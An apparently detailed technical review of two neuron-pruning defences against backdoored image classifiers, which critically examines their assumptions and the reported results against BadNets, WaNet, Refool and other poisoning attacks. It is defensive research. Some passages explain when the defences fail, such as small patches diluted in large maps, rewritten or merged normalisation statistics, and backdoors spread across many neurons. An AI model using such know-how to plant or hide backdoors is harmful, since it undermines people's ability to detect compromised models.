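The corollary follows from the mixture assumption, under which a benign neuron's values form a single, nearly Gaussian group. But EP measures how far a neuron's values are from a Gaussian distribution, and they can be far from it for reasons unrelated to a trigger.

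The clearest case is a neuron that responds to one class, like the frog detector in the previous section. Its values have the same distribution as the backdoor neuron's, so its standardised entropy is also 1.02 nats. If frogs raised its value to 8 instead, the entropy would be 0.79, and the benign neuron would look more suspicious than the backdoor neuron. No threshold can separate the two neurons here, although Zheng and colleagues write that a suitable one can "perfectly separate" benign and backdoor neurons.

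Such neurons should be most common in late layers, where the network has to tell the classes apart. Early neurons tend to respond to edges and colours, which occur in most classes.

An airplane detector is harder still to judge. If the attacker picked the 4,500 images at random, about 450 were already airplanes, so the training set contains about 8,550 images labelled "airplane", 19% of the total. A late neuron that fires for all of them has a standardised entropy of 0.97, slightly below that of the backdoor neuron. Removing it might well weaken the attack, since the backdoor has to make the network answer "airplane" somehow, but it could also make real airplanes harder to recognise. This would be a hybrid neuron, and its entropy does not measure how much it contributes to the backdoor or to normal recognition.

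A neuron's pre-activations can have low entropy without forming two separate groups. An exponential distribution has a single peak and a long tail on one side, and its entropy is exactly 1 nat when its variance is 1. A neuron could have a distribution like this if it responds to a feature that appears faintly in many images and strongly in a few.

Taking the maximum over the map also skews the distributions of benign neurons, which lowers their entropy below the ceiling. For a large map of independent Gaussian values, the distribution of the maximum approaches a Gumbel distribution, whose standardised entropy is 1.33. That is lower than the 1.36 of a backdoor neuron whose groups lie only 3 units apart. But the effect should be similar for all the neurons in a layer, so it largely cancels when EP compares each neuron with the others in its layer.

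Class-selective neurons don't cancel in the same way, and their effect on EP depends on how many there are. Suppose a layer of 512 neurons has one backdoor neuron and ten class-selective ones, each with an entropy of 1.02, and the rest are Gaussian. The default cut-off, three standard deviations below the layer's average, is about 1.24, so EP removes the backdoor neuron and the ten harmless ones. If half the layer were class-selective, the average would drop to 1.22 and the standard deviation would rise to 0.20, which would lower the cut-off to 0.62, and EP would remove nothing.

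A fixed patch makes the problem less severe. Frogs differ, so a frog detector's high values vary, whereas a filter over the patch returns nearly the same value each time. Suppose the poisoned group is still centred at 6 but has a standard deviation of only 0.2. The backdoor neuron's standardised entropy then falls from 1.02 to 0.87, below that of the frog detector. Reflection and warping triggers vary with the image, so they should produce less uniform values and a smaller entropy gap.

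### Entropy against sensitivity

Zheng and colleagues tested whether class-selective neurons mislead EP in practice by plotting each neuron's entropy against its backdoor sensitivity α. The plots cover one layer in each of four backdoored ResNet-18 networks. That layer is in the first block of the last stage for BadNets and Blended, one stage earlier for WaNet, and in the final block for Refool.

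In all four, EP picked out the most sensitive neurons. This is direct evidence that neurons with odd distributions play a role in the backdoor, which the mixture assumption takes for granted. The evidence also comes from fairly late layers, where the objection is strongest. EP also flagged some neurons with low sensitivity, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these false positives may reduce clean accuracy.

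The pattern was clearest for the BadNets patch, where sensitivity in the layer reached about 15, a large change in loss for a single neuron. In the Refool layer it reached only about 1.5, yet the entropies there covered a wider range and went lower than in the other three layers. Something other than the backdoor probably lowered many of them, and class-selective neurons in the final block are a plausible cause. The amount of pruning EP needed is consistent with this. To bring attack success below 10%, EP pruned 2 neurons for BadNets but 79 for Refool, where BNP needed only 6.

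This evidence is limited because the researchers selected the layers as typical ones, and the plots don't show which images activate the falsely flagged neurons. The plots therefore can't confirm that those neurons respond to a class. The false flags did little damage in any case, since EP lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point in each of the seven main CIFAR-10 tests. Removing one neuron that detects frogs may have little effect on accuracy if the network has several.

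A defender could check a flagged neuron by looking at the images that give it the highest values. These would be frogs for a frog detector, but for a backdoor neuron in the CIFAR-10 case they would be a mixture of frogs, trucks and ships, all with the same small patch and the label "airplane". EP doesn't include this check, and its entropy calculation ignores the labels. The check would be harder if people couldn't easily see the trigger.

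### What the defender needs

EP requires the poisoned training set and enough computing power to train a network on it. The defender doesn't need to know which images are poisoned or which class the attacker chose. They need a separate set of clean images only to measure clean accuracy, and they don't retrain the network after pruning.

Zheng and colleagues specify a poisoning rate in their setting, but EP's calculation doesn't use it. Their conference slides list the cut-off as the method's only adjustable number. The poisoning rate still affects how well EP works, because a very small poisoned group barely changes the shape of the distribution.

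EP also can't show that a dataset is clean, because it ranks neurons within a layer and even an ordinary network has some neurons with lower entropy than the rest. A defender who runs it on harmless data may therefore prune a few class-selective neurons and wrongly conclude that they have removed a backdoor.

The method needs poisoned images in the data, although the defender doesn't have to know which ones they are. If the defender runs only benign images through the network, the second group disappears. The backdoor neuron in the example then follows N(0, 1), like the benign neuron, and both have an entropy of 1.419 nats. A defender who has only a trained model and a few hundred clean images therefore cannot use EP.

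## How do batch-normalisation statistics reveal one without poisoned data?

A defender may not have the poisoned images, but each channel's stored mean and variance still reflect them. Running benign images through the network gives the mean and variance that the channel has without poisoning. The two pairs should roughly agree in a benign neuron but differ in a backdoor neuron. BNP identifies the neurons where they differ most.

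### What a BN layer stores

A BN layer updates its stored statistics after every mini-batch of training. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) gives the rule as

$$\mu_{new} = (1-\lambda)\,\mu_{old} + \lambda\,\mu_{batch}, \qquad \sigma^2_{new} = (1-\lambda)\,\sigma^2_{old} + \lambda\,\sigma^2_{batch}$$

The constant λ is the weight of the newest batch. The rule doesn't use labels, the loss or gradients, so the values change whenever images pass through the layer in training mode.

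With a poisoning rate of 10%, a batch of 128 images contains about 13 with the trigger, so the stored mean and variance describe a mixture of benign and poisoned images. For the backdoor neuron in the invented example, the stored mean would be 0.6 and the stored variance 4.24, whereas a few hundred benign images would give a mean near 0 and a variance near 1. For a benign neuron, the stored statistics and the benign images would both give a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1.

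The mismatch is evidence that the training data contained something the defender's images lack. That could be a trigger or something harmless.

### From two differences to one score

The defender needs a single number per neuron that combines the difference in means with the difference in variances. Zheng and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They treat both distributions as Gaussian, which gives a closed formula:

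$$D_{KL} = \ln\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac12$$

Here μ and σ² come from the benign images, and μ̃ and σ̃² are the stored values. The first term compares the two spreads. In the example it is ln 2.059 = 0.722. The numerator of the second term is the average squared distance of the benign values from the stored mean, and the term is (1 + 0.36)/8.48 = 0.160. Subtracting ½ makes the total zero when the statistics match, because the first term is then 0 and the second is ½. The backdoor neuron's divergence is therefore

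$$0.722 + 0.160 - 0.5 \approx 0.38$$

and the benign neuron's is about 0. Most of the 0.38 comes from the variance. If the two means were equal, the divergence would still be 0.34.

Multiplying all of a neuron's values by a constant leaves the divergence unchanged, so the defender can skip the standardisation that EP requires. The order of the two distributions matters, and putting the stored Gaussian first would change the example's divergence to 1.08.

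The Gaussian formula describes a backdoor neuron poorly, because the neuron's training values form two groups. The exact divergence between N(0, 1) and the two-group mixture is about 0.105, or −ln 0.9, and cannot exceed that however far the trigger moves the neuron's values. The Gaussian version keeps growing with the shift, and reaches 0.75 if the poisoned group lies at 10. This inaccuracy helps the defender, because neurons that react more strongly to the trigger get higher scores. The defender couldn't compute the exact divergence anyway, since the layer stores only a mean and a variance.

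### The procedure

BNP has five steps:

1. The defender runs their benign images through the network in inference mode.
2. For each channel, they calculate the mean and variance of the convolution's output over all images and all positions in the map.
3. They read the channel's stored mean and variance from the BN layer that follows.
4. They calculate the KL divergence between the two Gaussians.
5. In each layer, they prune the neurons whose divergence is more than u standard deviations above the layer's average.

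Inference mode matters in the first step because training mode would overwrite the evidence. With λ = 0.1, four batches of benign images would replace about a third of each stored value. (Some defenders overwrite the statistics on purpose, as a repair.)

Zheng and colleagues set the threshold u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and to 4 for Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. According to its documentation, BackdoorBench's separate implementation, *defense.bnp*, has a minimum and maximum u and saves the results for every threshold tested. The method can score 4,800 of the 4,810 neurons in a ResNet-18. The other ten are output units, which have no BN layer.

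BNP needs only a single pass over the benign images, without labels, gradients or retraining. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, it took 0.39 seconds, compared with 10.69 for EP and 25.68 for ANP.

BNP's cut-off depends on the divergences of all the neurons in a layer, so even a tiny divergence can exceed it. In a layer of 512 neurons with one backdoor neuron at 0.38 and the rest at 0, the default cut-off is 0.051. If the backdoor neuron's divergence were only 0.01, the cut-off would fall to about 0.001. If a tenth of the layer's neurons diverged by the same amount, the cut-off would rise to that amount and BNP would remove none of them.

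### A small patch in a large map

The example has so far given each neuron one value per image. Ioffe and Szegedy, however, normalise all the positions in a channel's map together, so that the layer treats a feature the same way wherever it appears. The stored mean and variance therefore cover every position, whereas EP uses only the largest value.

A defender who mixed up the two would find a mismatch in every neuron. For example, the largest of 16 independent draws from N(0, 1) has a mean of about 1.8 and a variance of about 0.3. Comparing these with a stored mean of 0 and variance of 1 would give a divergence of 1.8, even in a neuron with no connection to a backdoor.

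Averaging over positions also weakens the trace of a small patch. In the last stage of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, each map has 4×4 positions, so a batch of 128 images gives 2,048 values per channel. If the trigger shifts one position in each poisoned image, it changes only about 13 of them. The weight of the poisoned group drops from 10% to 0.6%, and the divergence from 0.38 to about 0.01. Earlier stages have larger maps, and the effect there is much worse:

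| Positions per map | Shifted share of values | Stored variance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions shifted | 10% | 4.24 | 0.38 |
| 4×4, one shifted | 0.6% | 1.22 | 0.01 |
| 8×8, one shifted | 0.16% | 1.06 | 0.0008 |
| 16×16, one shifted | 0.04% | 1.01 | 0.00005 |
| 32×32, one shifted | 0.01% | 1.004 | 0.000003 |

Assuming that only one position shifts is pessimistic for late layers, where each position depends on a large part of the image and a patch may affect several positions.

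Sampling error determines whether such small divergences are detectable. For a benign Gaussian neuron measured on n independent values, the estimated divergence averages about 1/n. With 500 images and a 4×4 map, that is about 0.0001 if all positions vary independently and 0.002 if the positions within an image always vary together. A divergence of 0.01 is above both. For a 32×32 map, the range is 0.000002 to 0.002, so a divergence of 0.000003 would probably be indistinguishable from sampling error. BNP should therefore find patch-sensitive neurons mainly in late layers, where maps are smaller.

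Zheng and colleagues plotted divergence against backdoor sensitivity for the same four layers as in their entropy plots. For the BadNets patch, the divergences reach only about 0.002. For Blended, whose trigger covers the whole image, they reach about 0.8 in the same layer, roughly 400 times as much. They reach about 0.03 for WaNet in a layer with 8×8 maps, and about 1.2 for Refool in the final block.

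Dilution would produce a gap in this direction, but in the example that gap is only a factor of about 38. The rest could come from shifts of different sizes. A shift of 3.8 at one position in 16 would give 0.002, and a shift of 10 at every position would give 0.75. The plots don't show the maps, so they can't confirm this explanation.

In all four layers, BNP flagged the most sensitive neurons, along with some that had low sensitivity. The BadNets layer had the smallest divergences but the highest sensitivity, so a defender cannot judge how dangerous a neuron is from the size of its divergence alone. A fixed cut-off of 0.05 would have missed every neuron in the BadNets and WaNet layers, which is a good reason to compare each neuron with the others in its layer.

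Dilution isn't an issue for fully connected layers, where each unit has one value per input, and it matters less when the trigger is an entire image. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) studies such an attack in federated learning, where many clients train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. The malicious clients replace 30% of their images with unrelated ones, such as handwritten digits when the model is for CIFAR-10, and label them all as one class. They also keep their weights close to those of a benign model, which was enough to evade two defences that compare model updates.

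The server in this setting has no images, so the researchers' defence, BNGuard, compares the clients' models with each other. It clusters the stored means and variances of each model's first BN layer and excludes the outliers. The unrelated images can change the values at every position in that layer, although it would be the worst place to look for a 3×3 patch. In their experiments, BNGuard was consistently more robust than existing defences. This supports using BN statistics as a sign of poisoning, but it doesn't test BNP's choice of what to prune, because BNGuard identifies suspect models rather than suspect neurons.

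### Mismatch without a backdoor

In theory, every benign neuron has a divergence of zero. But in the plots for Blended and Refool, the vertical axis appears to start above zero, which suggests that even the neurons BNP did not prune had a noticeable divergence. A trigger that covers the whole image may have shifted most of the layer slightly, but several causes unrelated to an attack could also explain this.

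The simplest source of divergence in benign neurons is sampling error. If the neurons are Gaussian, the resulting divergences follow an exponential distribution, and about 2% of them lie more than three standard deviations above the average. BNP would therefore prune about 9 of the 512 neurons in a layer even in a clean network. A neuron with a divergence of 0.38 would raise the cut-off far above this noise, and BNP would no longer flag these benign neurons. Like EP, BNP cannot show that a network is free of backdoors.

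Another cause is data augmentation, the random cropping, flipping or recolouring of training images. The stored statistics describe the altered images, while the defender's images are usually unaltered. *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms* (2020) notes that augmented images often look unnatural and differ from the images the network is used on. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that using a single BN layer for its simple and complex augmentations made results significantly worse, which it attributes to large differences in low-level statistics.

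Milder augmentation seems to matter less. In *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, Wu and Johnson (2021) recalculated the stored statistics of a ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet photo collection, from unaugmented validation images. The error rate on those images rose only from 23.4% to 23.8%. This evidence is indirect, because a few neurons could have mismatched statistics without much effect on overall accuracy. A defender who knows how the supplier augmented the data can avoid the problem by augmenting the benign images in the same way.

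Augmentation can also remove part of the trigger. *BackdoorBench* suggests that the BadNets patch is too small to withstand augmentation, which would explain why networks learn this backdoor relatively slowly. Suppose the training code adds a 4-pixel border to each 32×32 image and then takes a random 32×32 crop. A 3×3 patch in the corner of the image would stay whole in only 25 of the 81 possible crops, so the share of training images with an intact patch would fall from 10% to about 3%.

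The stored statistics are also a moving average, which gives more weight to recent batches. With λ = 0.1, the last 22 batches have 90% of the weight. At 128 images per batch, the stored values mostly describe about 2,800 of the 45,000 images. The share of poisoned images among them will still be close to 10%, so the weighting mainly adds some noise.

A larger error can arise if the weights are still changing, because the average then includes values from older versions of the network. Wu and Johnson trained a ResNet-50 with very large batches and compared its stored statistics with those recalculated while the weights were held fixed. After 30 of 100 epochs (passes over the training data), the error rate was 52.8% with the stored statistics and about 39.4% with the recalculated ones. By the end of training, the two rates were 24.0% and 23.7%. Zheng and colleagues lower the learning rate along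 a cosine curve, so their weights should change very little in the final epochs. The stored statistics are more likely to be inaccurate if a defender receives a half-trained checkpoint.

The most serious cause of a mismatch in the statistics, other than a backdoor, is probably a benign set from a different source, such as another camera. When Wu and Johnson calculated the ResNet-50's statistics from 1,000 images with altered contrast and then tested it on normal images, the error rate rose from 23.4% to 39.7%. The weights were the same in both tests, so the statistics of the two kinds of image must have differed substantially.

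Zheng and colleagues tested BNP after replacing 10% of the data with distorted images. Attack success stayed below 2% for all four kinds of distortion, but clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 91.0% with artificial snowflakes and to 91.2% with speckled noise. BNP probably removed some useful neurons that reacted to the distortion. The test doesn't cover a benign set that comes entirely from another source.

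These causes do more damage when they affect a layer's neurons unevenly. If every neuron's mismatch grows by the same amount, the layer's average and the cut-off rise together, so BNP would flag the same neurons as before. Noise from the moving average comes closest to having this even effect. Outdated statistics also affect the whole network, but they have more effect on the neurons whose weights are changing fastest. Augmentation and a different image source probably have the least even effects. For example, a change in colour balance would shift colour-sensitive neurons much more than neurons that detect edges, and BNP could mistake the colour-sensitive neurons for backdoor neurons.

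### Why frog detectors are less of a problem

EP can wrongly flag class-selective neurons such as the frog detector, but BNP doesn't use the shape of the distribution. The frog detector has the same stored mean and variance as the backdoor neuron, but frogs make up a tenth of the defender's images, just as they do in the training data. The frog detector's mean and variance on the defender's images therefore match the stored values, and the divergence is about 0.

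The benign set must contain the classes in roughly the same proportions as the training data. If only 5% of the defender's images were frogs, the detector's divergence would be 0.05, and with no frogs it would be 0.38, the same as the backdoor neuron's. A random sample of 500 images would contain about 50 frogs, give or take 7. With only 37, the divergence would be about 0.01, as high as for a neuron that detects a small patch in a 4×4 map. Choosing 50 images from each class would remove this source of error.

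The airplane detector also fires for the mislabelled images, so it fires for 19% of the poisoned training set but only 10% of the benign images. Its divergence is 0.06, well below the backdoor neuron's 0.38, but BNP might still prune it if the statistics of the layer's other neurons matched closely between the two datasets. BNP separates the two neurons better than EP here, because EP gives them almost the same score.

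The two signals can also complement each other. In a talk on the malware defence PBP, Nguyen (2025) describes using activations and BN statistics together to choose suspect neurons.

### When there is nothing to read

BNP needs a BN layer that still holds statistics from the poisoned training. Many networks, including most transformers, instead use layer normalisation, which calculates a new mean and variance from each input's own values, both in training and in use. The network learns a scale and a shift but keeps no running average of the data, so the defender has nothing to compare with the statistics of the benign images. Two of the four networks in *BackdoorBench*, ConvNeXt-tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, use layer normalisation. EP could still work on them in principle, because it measures the neurons' values directly, but the defender would need the poisoned training set.

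Even a network trained with BN may arrive without its statistics. Ioffe and Szegedy note that the two constants a BN layer applies at inference can absorb the learned scale and shift:

$$y = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}\,x + \left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}\right)$$

Suppliers often merge batch normalisation into the convolution to make the network faster. The defender then has two constants in place of γ, β, μ and σ², and cannot recover the mean and variance from them. An attacker who supplies the model can also rewrite the stored statistics without changing the model's output.

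Fine-tuning can cause a similar problem by accident. Wu and Johnson describe a common practice of adapting a pretrained network to a new task while keeping its BN statistics frozen. If the original training data were clean and the new data poisoned, the network could learn a backdoor while its stored mean and variance still described only the clean data. BNP would then find a mismatch wherever fine-tuning had changed a neuron's values on benign images, but the poisoned images would not have affected the stored statistics.

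## Which neurons get pruned, and how well does it work?

EP and BNP both compare each neuron with the others in its layer, so the number of neurons they remove depends on how far from the layer's average the defender sets the cut-off. Zheng and colleagues use the same rule for both scores.

### The cut-off

In symbols, the two methods remove neuron k if:

$$h_k < \bar h - u\,s_h \quad \text{(EP)} \qquad\qquad K_k > \bar K + u\,s_K \quad \text{(BNP)}$$

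h_k and K_k are the entropy and divergence of neuron k, the bars mark the layer's averages, and s_h and s_K are the standard deviations within the layer. The defender sets u once for the whole network. Zheng and colleagues use u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 4 on Tiny-ImageNet, regardless of the attack.

The rule works only if abnormal neurons are rare in their layer, because they also increase the standard deviation. Suppose a share p of the neurons have the same abnormal score a and all the others have the score b. The average is b + p(a − b) and the standard deviation is |a − b|√(p(1 − p)). Measured in standard deviations, the abnormal neurons' distance from the average is

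$$\frac{(1-p)\,|a-b|}{|a-b|\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The gap between a and b cancels out, so it makes no difference how abnormal the backdoor neurons are. One backdoor neuron among 512 is 22.6 standard deviations from the average. At u = 3, the defender removes all the backdoor neurons if there are 51, each 3.01 standard deviations away, but none if there are 52, because the distance falls to 2.97. In general, no neuron in this calculation exceeds the cut-off once p reaches 1/(1 + u²), which is 10% at u = 3.

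Real scores take more than two values, but Cantelli's inequality gives the same ceiling for any set of scores. The share of a layer that the defender can prune is always below 1/(1 + u²). For a ResNet-18, whose layers have between 64 and 512 neurons, this works out as follows:

| u | Ceiling per layer | Most neurons, layer of 64 | Most neurons, layer of 512 | Most neurons, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
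| 2 | 20% | 12 | 102 | 950 |
| 3 | 10% | 6 | 51 | 470 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 3 | 30 | 275 |
| 6 | 2.7% | 1 | 13 | 115 |

The ceiling limits the damage to clean accuracy because, at u = 3, the method can prune at most a tenth of a layer's neurons, even if the scores are badly misleading. It also limits the damage to a clean network, where a relative cut-off still flags some neurons. But if a backdoor occupies more of a layer's neurons than the ceiling allows, the method will miss some of them.

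A few extreme neurons can also raise the cut-off so much that BNP misses milder ones. For example, a layer of 512 neurons might have one with a divergence of 5, five with a divergence of 0.38 and the rest with 0. At u = 3 the cut-off is 0.68, so BNP removes only the most extreme neuron. Zheng and colleagues calculate the cut-off only once, but recalculating it for the remaining 511 neurons would lower it to 0.12, and BNP would then remove the other five as well.

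### Results on CIFAR-10

In their 2022 experiments, Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for each attack, using a poisoning rate of 10%. Training ran for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 100 on Tiny-ImageNet. They held out a tenth of the images for validation and repair. For defences that need benign images, they provided 500 on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on Tiny-ImageNet.

They compared EP and BNP with five other defences. The strongest were ANP, which looks for neurons sensitive to small weight changes, and neural attention distillation (NAD). NAD fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on benign images, then trains the original network to match the copy's internal responses. The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success, as percentages.

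| Attack | No defence | EP | BNP | ANP | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets A2O | 93.9 / 100.0 | 93.9 / 0.9 | 93.6 / 1.6 | 93.5 / 3.5 | 93.4 / 2.4 |
| BadNets A2A | 94.6 / 93.9 | 94.5 / 0.6 | 94.3 / 0.7 | 90.3 / 86.2 | 92.2 / 2.1 |
| CLA | 95.0 / 98.8 | 94.4 / 0.9 | 94.1 / 7.0 | 91.1 / 11.8 | 91.4 / 15.3 |
| WaNet | 94.1 / 99.7 | 93.8 / 2.8 | 94.1 / 3.4 | 94.1 / 0.5 | 93.1 / 3.1 |
| Blended | 94.2 / 99.6 | 93.7 / 2.2 | 94.2 / 2.7 | 93.7 / 5.0 | 92.7 / 1.6 |
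| Refool | 94.2 / 98.4 | 93.4 / 8.9 | 93.7 / 6.5 | 91.7 / 27.0 | 91.6 / 6.7 |
| IAB | 93.9 / 97.9 | 93.2 / 0.9 | 93.2 / 0.6 | 93.5 / 10.6 | 92.1 / 19.5 |

Attack success averaged over the seven attacks is 2.5% after EP, 3.2% after BNP, 7.2% after NAD and 20.7% after ANP. EP and BNP reduce clean accuracy by about 0.4 points on average, compared with 1.7 for ANP and 1.9 for NAD. Much of ANP's poor average comes from the all-to-all attack, but ANP is the best of the four defences against WaNet.

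An attack success rate just under 1% probably means the backdoor is gone. A network with 94% accuracy misclassifies 6% of images, and if these mistakes fell evenly across the nine wrong classes, about 0.7% of non-airplane images would be labelled "airplane" even without a backdoor.

In Zheng and colleagues' results table, EP brings the attack success rate below 1% for four of the seven attacks and BNP for only two, although they write that both methods eliminate the backdoor with a rate below 1%. EP leaves 8.90% on Refool, so about one reflected image in eleven would still trigger the attack. BNP leaves 7.03% on CLA and 6.48% on Refool. These are still large reductions from nearly 100%.

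They also read too much into a small rise in clean accuracy, which they take as a sign that backdoor neurons harm normal classification. In the BadNets all-to-one test, EP raised clean accuracy from 93.86% to 93.88%, a difference of two images in CIFAR-10's 10,000-image test set.

### Why are CLA and Refool harder?

Zheng and colleagues suggest that Refool's benign and poisoned pre-activations have similar means and variances, which makes the two groups harder to separate. This explanation fits the entropy and divergence calculations and is plausible for a trigger that changes from image to image.

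The number of poisoned images may also matter. *BackdoorBench* classes both CLA and Refool as attacks that keep the correct labels, so the attacker can poison only images that already belong to the target class. The target class in CIFAR-10, airplanes, makes up 10% of the images, so a 10% poisoning rate would mean putting the trigger on every airplane. That rate would be impossible on Tiny-ImageNet, where each of the 200 classes has only 0.5% of the images. If the attacks did keep the labels, the poisoned share on Tiny-ImageNet must have been well below the stated 10%, and it may have been lower on CIFAR-10 too. A smaller poisoned group would weaken both the entropy signal and the mismatch in the BN statistics.

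This can't be the whole explanation, because EP and BNP both did very well against CLA on Tiny-ImageNet. But the attack was weak there, with a success rate of only 57% before any defence.

### Results on Tiny-ImageNet

Tiny-ImageNet is a harder test, with 20 times as many classes and a clean accuracy of only 53% to 67% before any defence. Zheng and colleagues left out the all-to-all attack because they could not get it to work with so many classes, and they added the SSBA attack.

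| Attack | No defence | EP | BNP | ANP | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets A2O | 61.4 / 97.4 | 60.7 / 0.9 | 61.6 / 1.6 | 53.9 / 4.0 | 44.2 / 90.1 |
| CLA | 65.6 / 56.6 | 64.5 / 0.1 | 64.9 / 0.1 | 59.7 / 3.6 | 62.8 / 17.4 |
| WaNet | 61.5 / 100.0 | 60.5 / 0.0 | 61.6 / 0.0 | 54.8 / 87.0 | 53.4 / 100.0 |
| Refool | 53.3 / 80.6 | 51.3 / 17.1 | 52.4 / 23.8 | 50.7 / 0.2 | 51.1 / 70.6 |
| Blended | 62.9 / 99.8 | 60.7 / 0.7 | 60.8 / 0.9 | 62.5 / 0.6 | 57.4 / 55.6 |
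| IAB | 61.4 / 98.3 | 61.3 / 0.6 | 61.3 / 0.6 | 61.4 / 4.7 | 53.3 / 98.9 |
| SSBA | 66.5 / 99.8 | 64.2 / 0.1 | 64.6 / 0.0 | 61.0 / 1.0 | 52.5 / 25.1 |

EP and BNP outperform ANP and NAD by a wider margin here. Attack success averages 2.8% after EP and 3.8% after BNP, compared with 14.4% after ANP and 65.4% after NAD. Clean accuracy falls by an average of 1.3 percentage points with EP and 0.8 with BNP.

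Zheng and colleagues again claim more than their results support when they write that their methods "totally remove the backdoor" and leave clean accuracy unaffected. Refool's attack success rate is still 17% after EP and 24% after BNP, while ANP reduces it to 0.2%. EP and BNP also each lose about two points of clean accuracy against Blended and SSBA.

Two of the entries may be mistakes. The attack success rates for BadNets all-to-one are 0.86% after EP and 1.60% after BNP, the same as those given for CIFAR-10. A copying error seems more likely than two datasets producing the same pair of values by chance. The other results do not depend on these entries.

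NAD's poor results may partly reflect a poorly chosen setting, such as the learning rate. In *TARE*, a 2026 comparison of defences, the backdoor survived when the researchers fine-tuned NAD's copy of the network at a learning rate of 0.01, so they had to raise the rate to 0.05.

ANP's average on CIFAR-10 looks more representative. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) retested ANP in 288 combinations of attack, dataset, network and poisoning rate. The median attack success rate after ANP was 25% with 10 benign images per class and 17% with 100. Zheng and colleagues gave ANP 50 benign images per class on CIFAR-10, and their average of 20.7% lies between those medians. The datasets and networks differ, so this is only a rough check, but it gives no reason to think Zheng and colleagues understated ANP's performance.

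### How many neurons does a defender have to remove?

Zheng and colleagues also measured how precisely each method finds backdoor neurons. They gradually changed the threshold until attack success fell below 10%, then counted the neurons they had pruned. They tested every attack on CIFAR-10 except SSBA, which they tested on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Attack | EP | BNP | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets A2O | 2 | 3 | 4 |
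| BadNets A2A | 7 | 10 | 235 |
| CLA | 19 | 71 | 256 |
| WaNet | 43 | 13 | 3 |
| Blended | 2 | 2 | 27 |
| Refool | 79 | 6 | 186 |
| IAB | 10 | 6 | 36 |
| SSBA | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Removing only 2 of 4,810 neurons cut the BadNets patch's attack success from 100% to 5%, while clean accuracy stayed at 93.86%. This is good evidence that a backdoor can depend on a few neurons. For Blended, EP and BNP each removed two neurons and had identical clean accuracy (94.21%) and attack success (3.40%), so they almost certainly chose the same pair.

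For other attacks, the two methods prune very different numbers of neurons. BNP disabled the Refool backdoor by pruning only six neurons, so most of the 79 that EP pruned were probably unnecessary. Against CLA, EP needed to prune 19, while BNP pruned 71. Neither score is consistently more precise, and ANP beat both methods against WaNet.

ANP pruned many neurons to get attack success below 10%, which reduced clean accuracy to 80.0% for the all-to-all attack and to 63.9% for Refool. EP and BNP kept clean accuracy above 93% in every CIFAR-10 test.

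These counts describe the best case, because the researchers measured attack success to decide when to stop pruning. A real defender has no triggered images and must choose u without this feedback. The counts therefore measure how well each score ranks the neurons, while the earlier tables give the results for a fixed threshold.

Some attacks might need more pruning than the cut-off allows. *BackdoorBench* tested ANP against SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a faint pattern to the whole image. At a 5% poisoning rate, ANP pruned 328 neurons, and the poisoned images still formed a separate cluster inside the network. At 10%, it pruned 466 and the cluster broke up. Pruning 466 neurons is nearly the maximum that EP or BNP could do on a ResNet-18 at u = 3. But ANP often prunes far more neurons than necessary, so a better ranking might disable SIG with fewer.

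### How sensitive are the methods to the threshold?

Zheng and colleagues say easy tuning is one of the main advantages of their methods. They varied u from 0 to 20 on CIFAR-10 and found that values around 3 worked against most attacks, with a wide range of acceptable values on either side. They say the best value inevitably changes between datasets, but they don't explain how a defender should choose it for a new dataset.

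The cut-off u can take a wider range of values when fewer neurons carry the backdoor. If two neurons in a layer of 512 carry it and have equal scores, they are 16 standard deviations from the average, so any u below 16 prunes them. If 40 neurons carry it, the distance is only 3.4. A defender who chose u = 4 would miss all of them, and one who chose a much lower value would begin to prune useful neurons.

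*BackdoorBench* gives a less favourable account of EP. It varied one important setting of each defence and tested the defences against BadNets and Blended at a poisoning rate of 5%. The pruning thresholds of EP, ANP and CLP very strongly affected both attack success and clean accuracy. The two accounts could both be right if EP's results are stable within a certain range of u and change abruptly outside it, but the defender would still need to know that range.

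One cautious approach is to lower u until accuracy on the benign images begins to fall, although the backdoor may still be active at that point.

### How many images and how much time?

Zheng and colleagues repeated their tests with 10 to 500 benign images, and BNP needed only 10 to remove the BadNets, CLA and Blended backdoors. Using more images made the results vary less from one sample to another, but improved the average only for Refool.

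BNP uses every position in a channel's map, so ten images provide 160 values per neuron in the last stage of a ResNet-18 and 10,240 in the first. The effective sample size is smaller because neighbouring positions resemble each other.

Still, BNP's success against BadNets is puzzling, because the divergences in the layer that Zheng and colleagues plotted reach only about 0.002. With 160 fully independent values, sampling error alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.006 in a benign neuron, so BNP could hardly have picked out the backdoor neurons there from ten images. It probably succeeded by removing neurons in other layers, where the mismatch was larger, although the published results do not identify them.

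Both methods are fast. BNP took 0.39 seconds on 500 CIFAR-10 images, about 1/66 of ANP's time. Ordinary fine-tuning took 12.35 seconds, fine-pruning 14.59 and NAD 22.08.

EP's time of 10.69 seconds is less informative, because EP is meant to run on the poisoned training set, which has 45,000 images. If the time grew in proportion to the number of images, the entropy calculation would take about 16 minutes. That is probably a small part of the total time, because the defender in this setting has to train the network first, for 150 epochs in these experiments.

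### Other networks

The main results all come from ResNet-18. Zheng and colleagues also tested WideResNet-28-1, a narrow network despite its name, with 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer. With the cut-off at u = 3, the defender can remove at most 1, 3 or 6 neurons from these layers, respectively.

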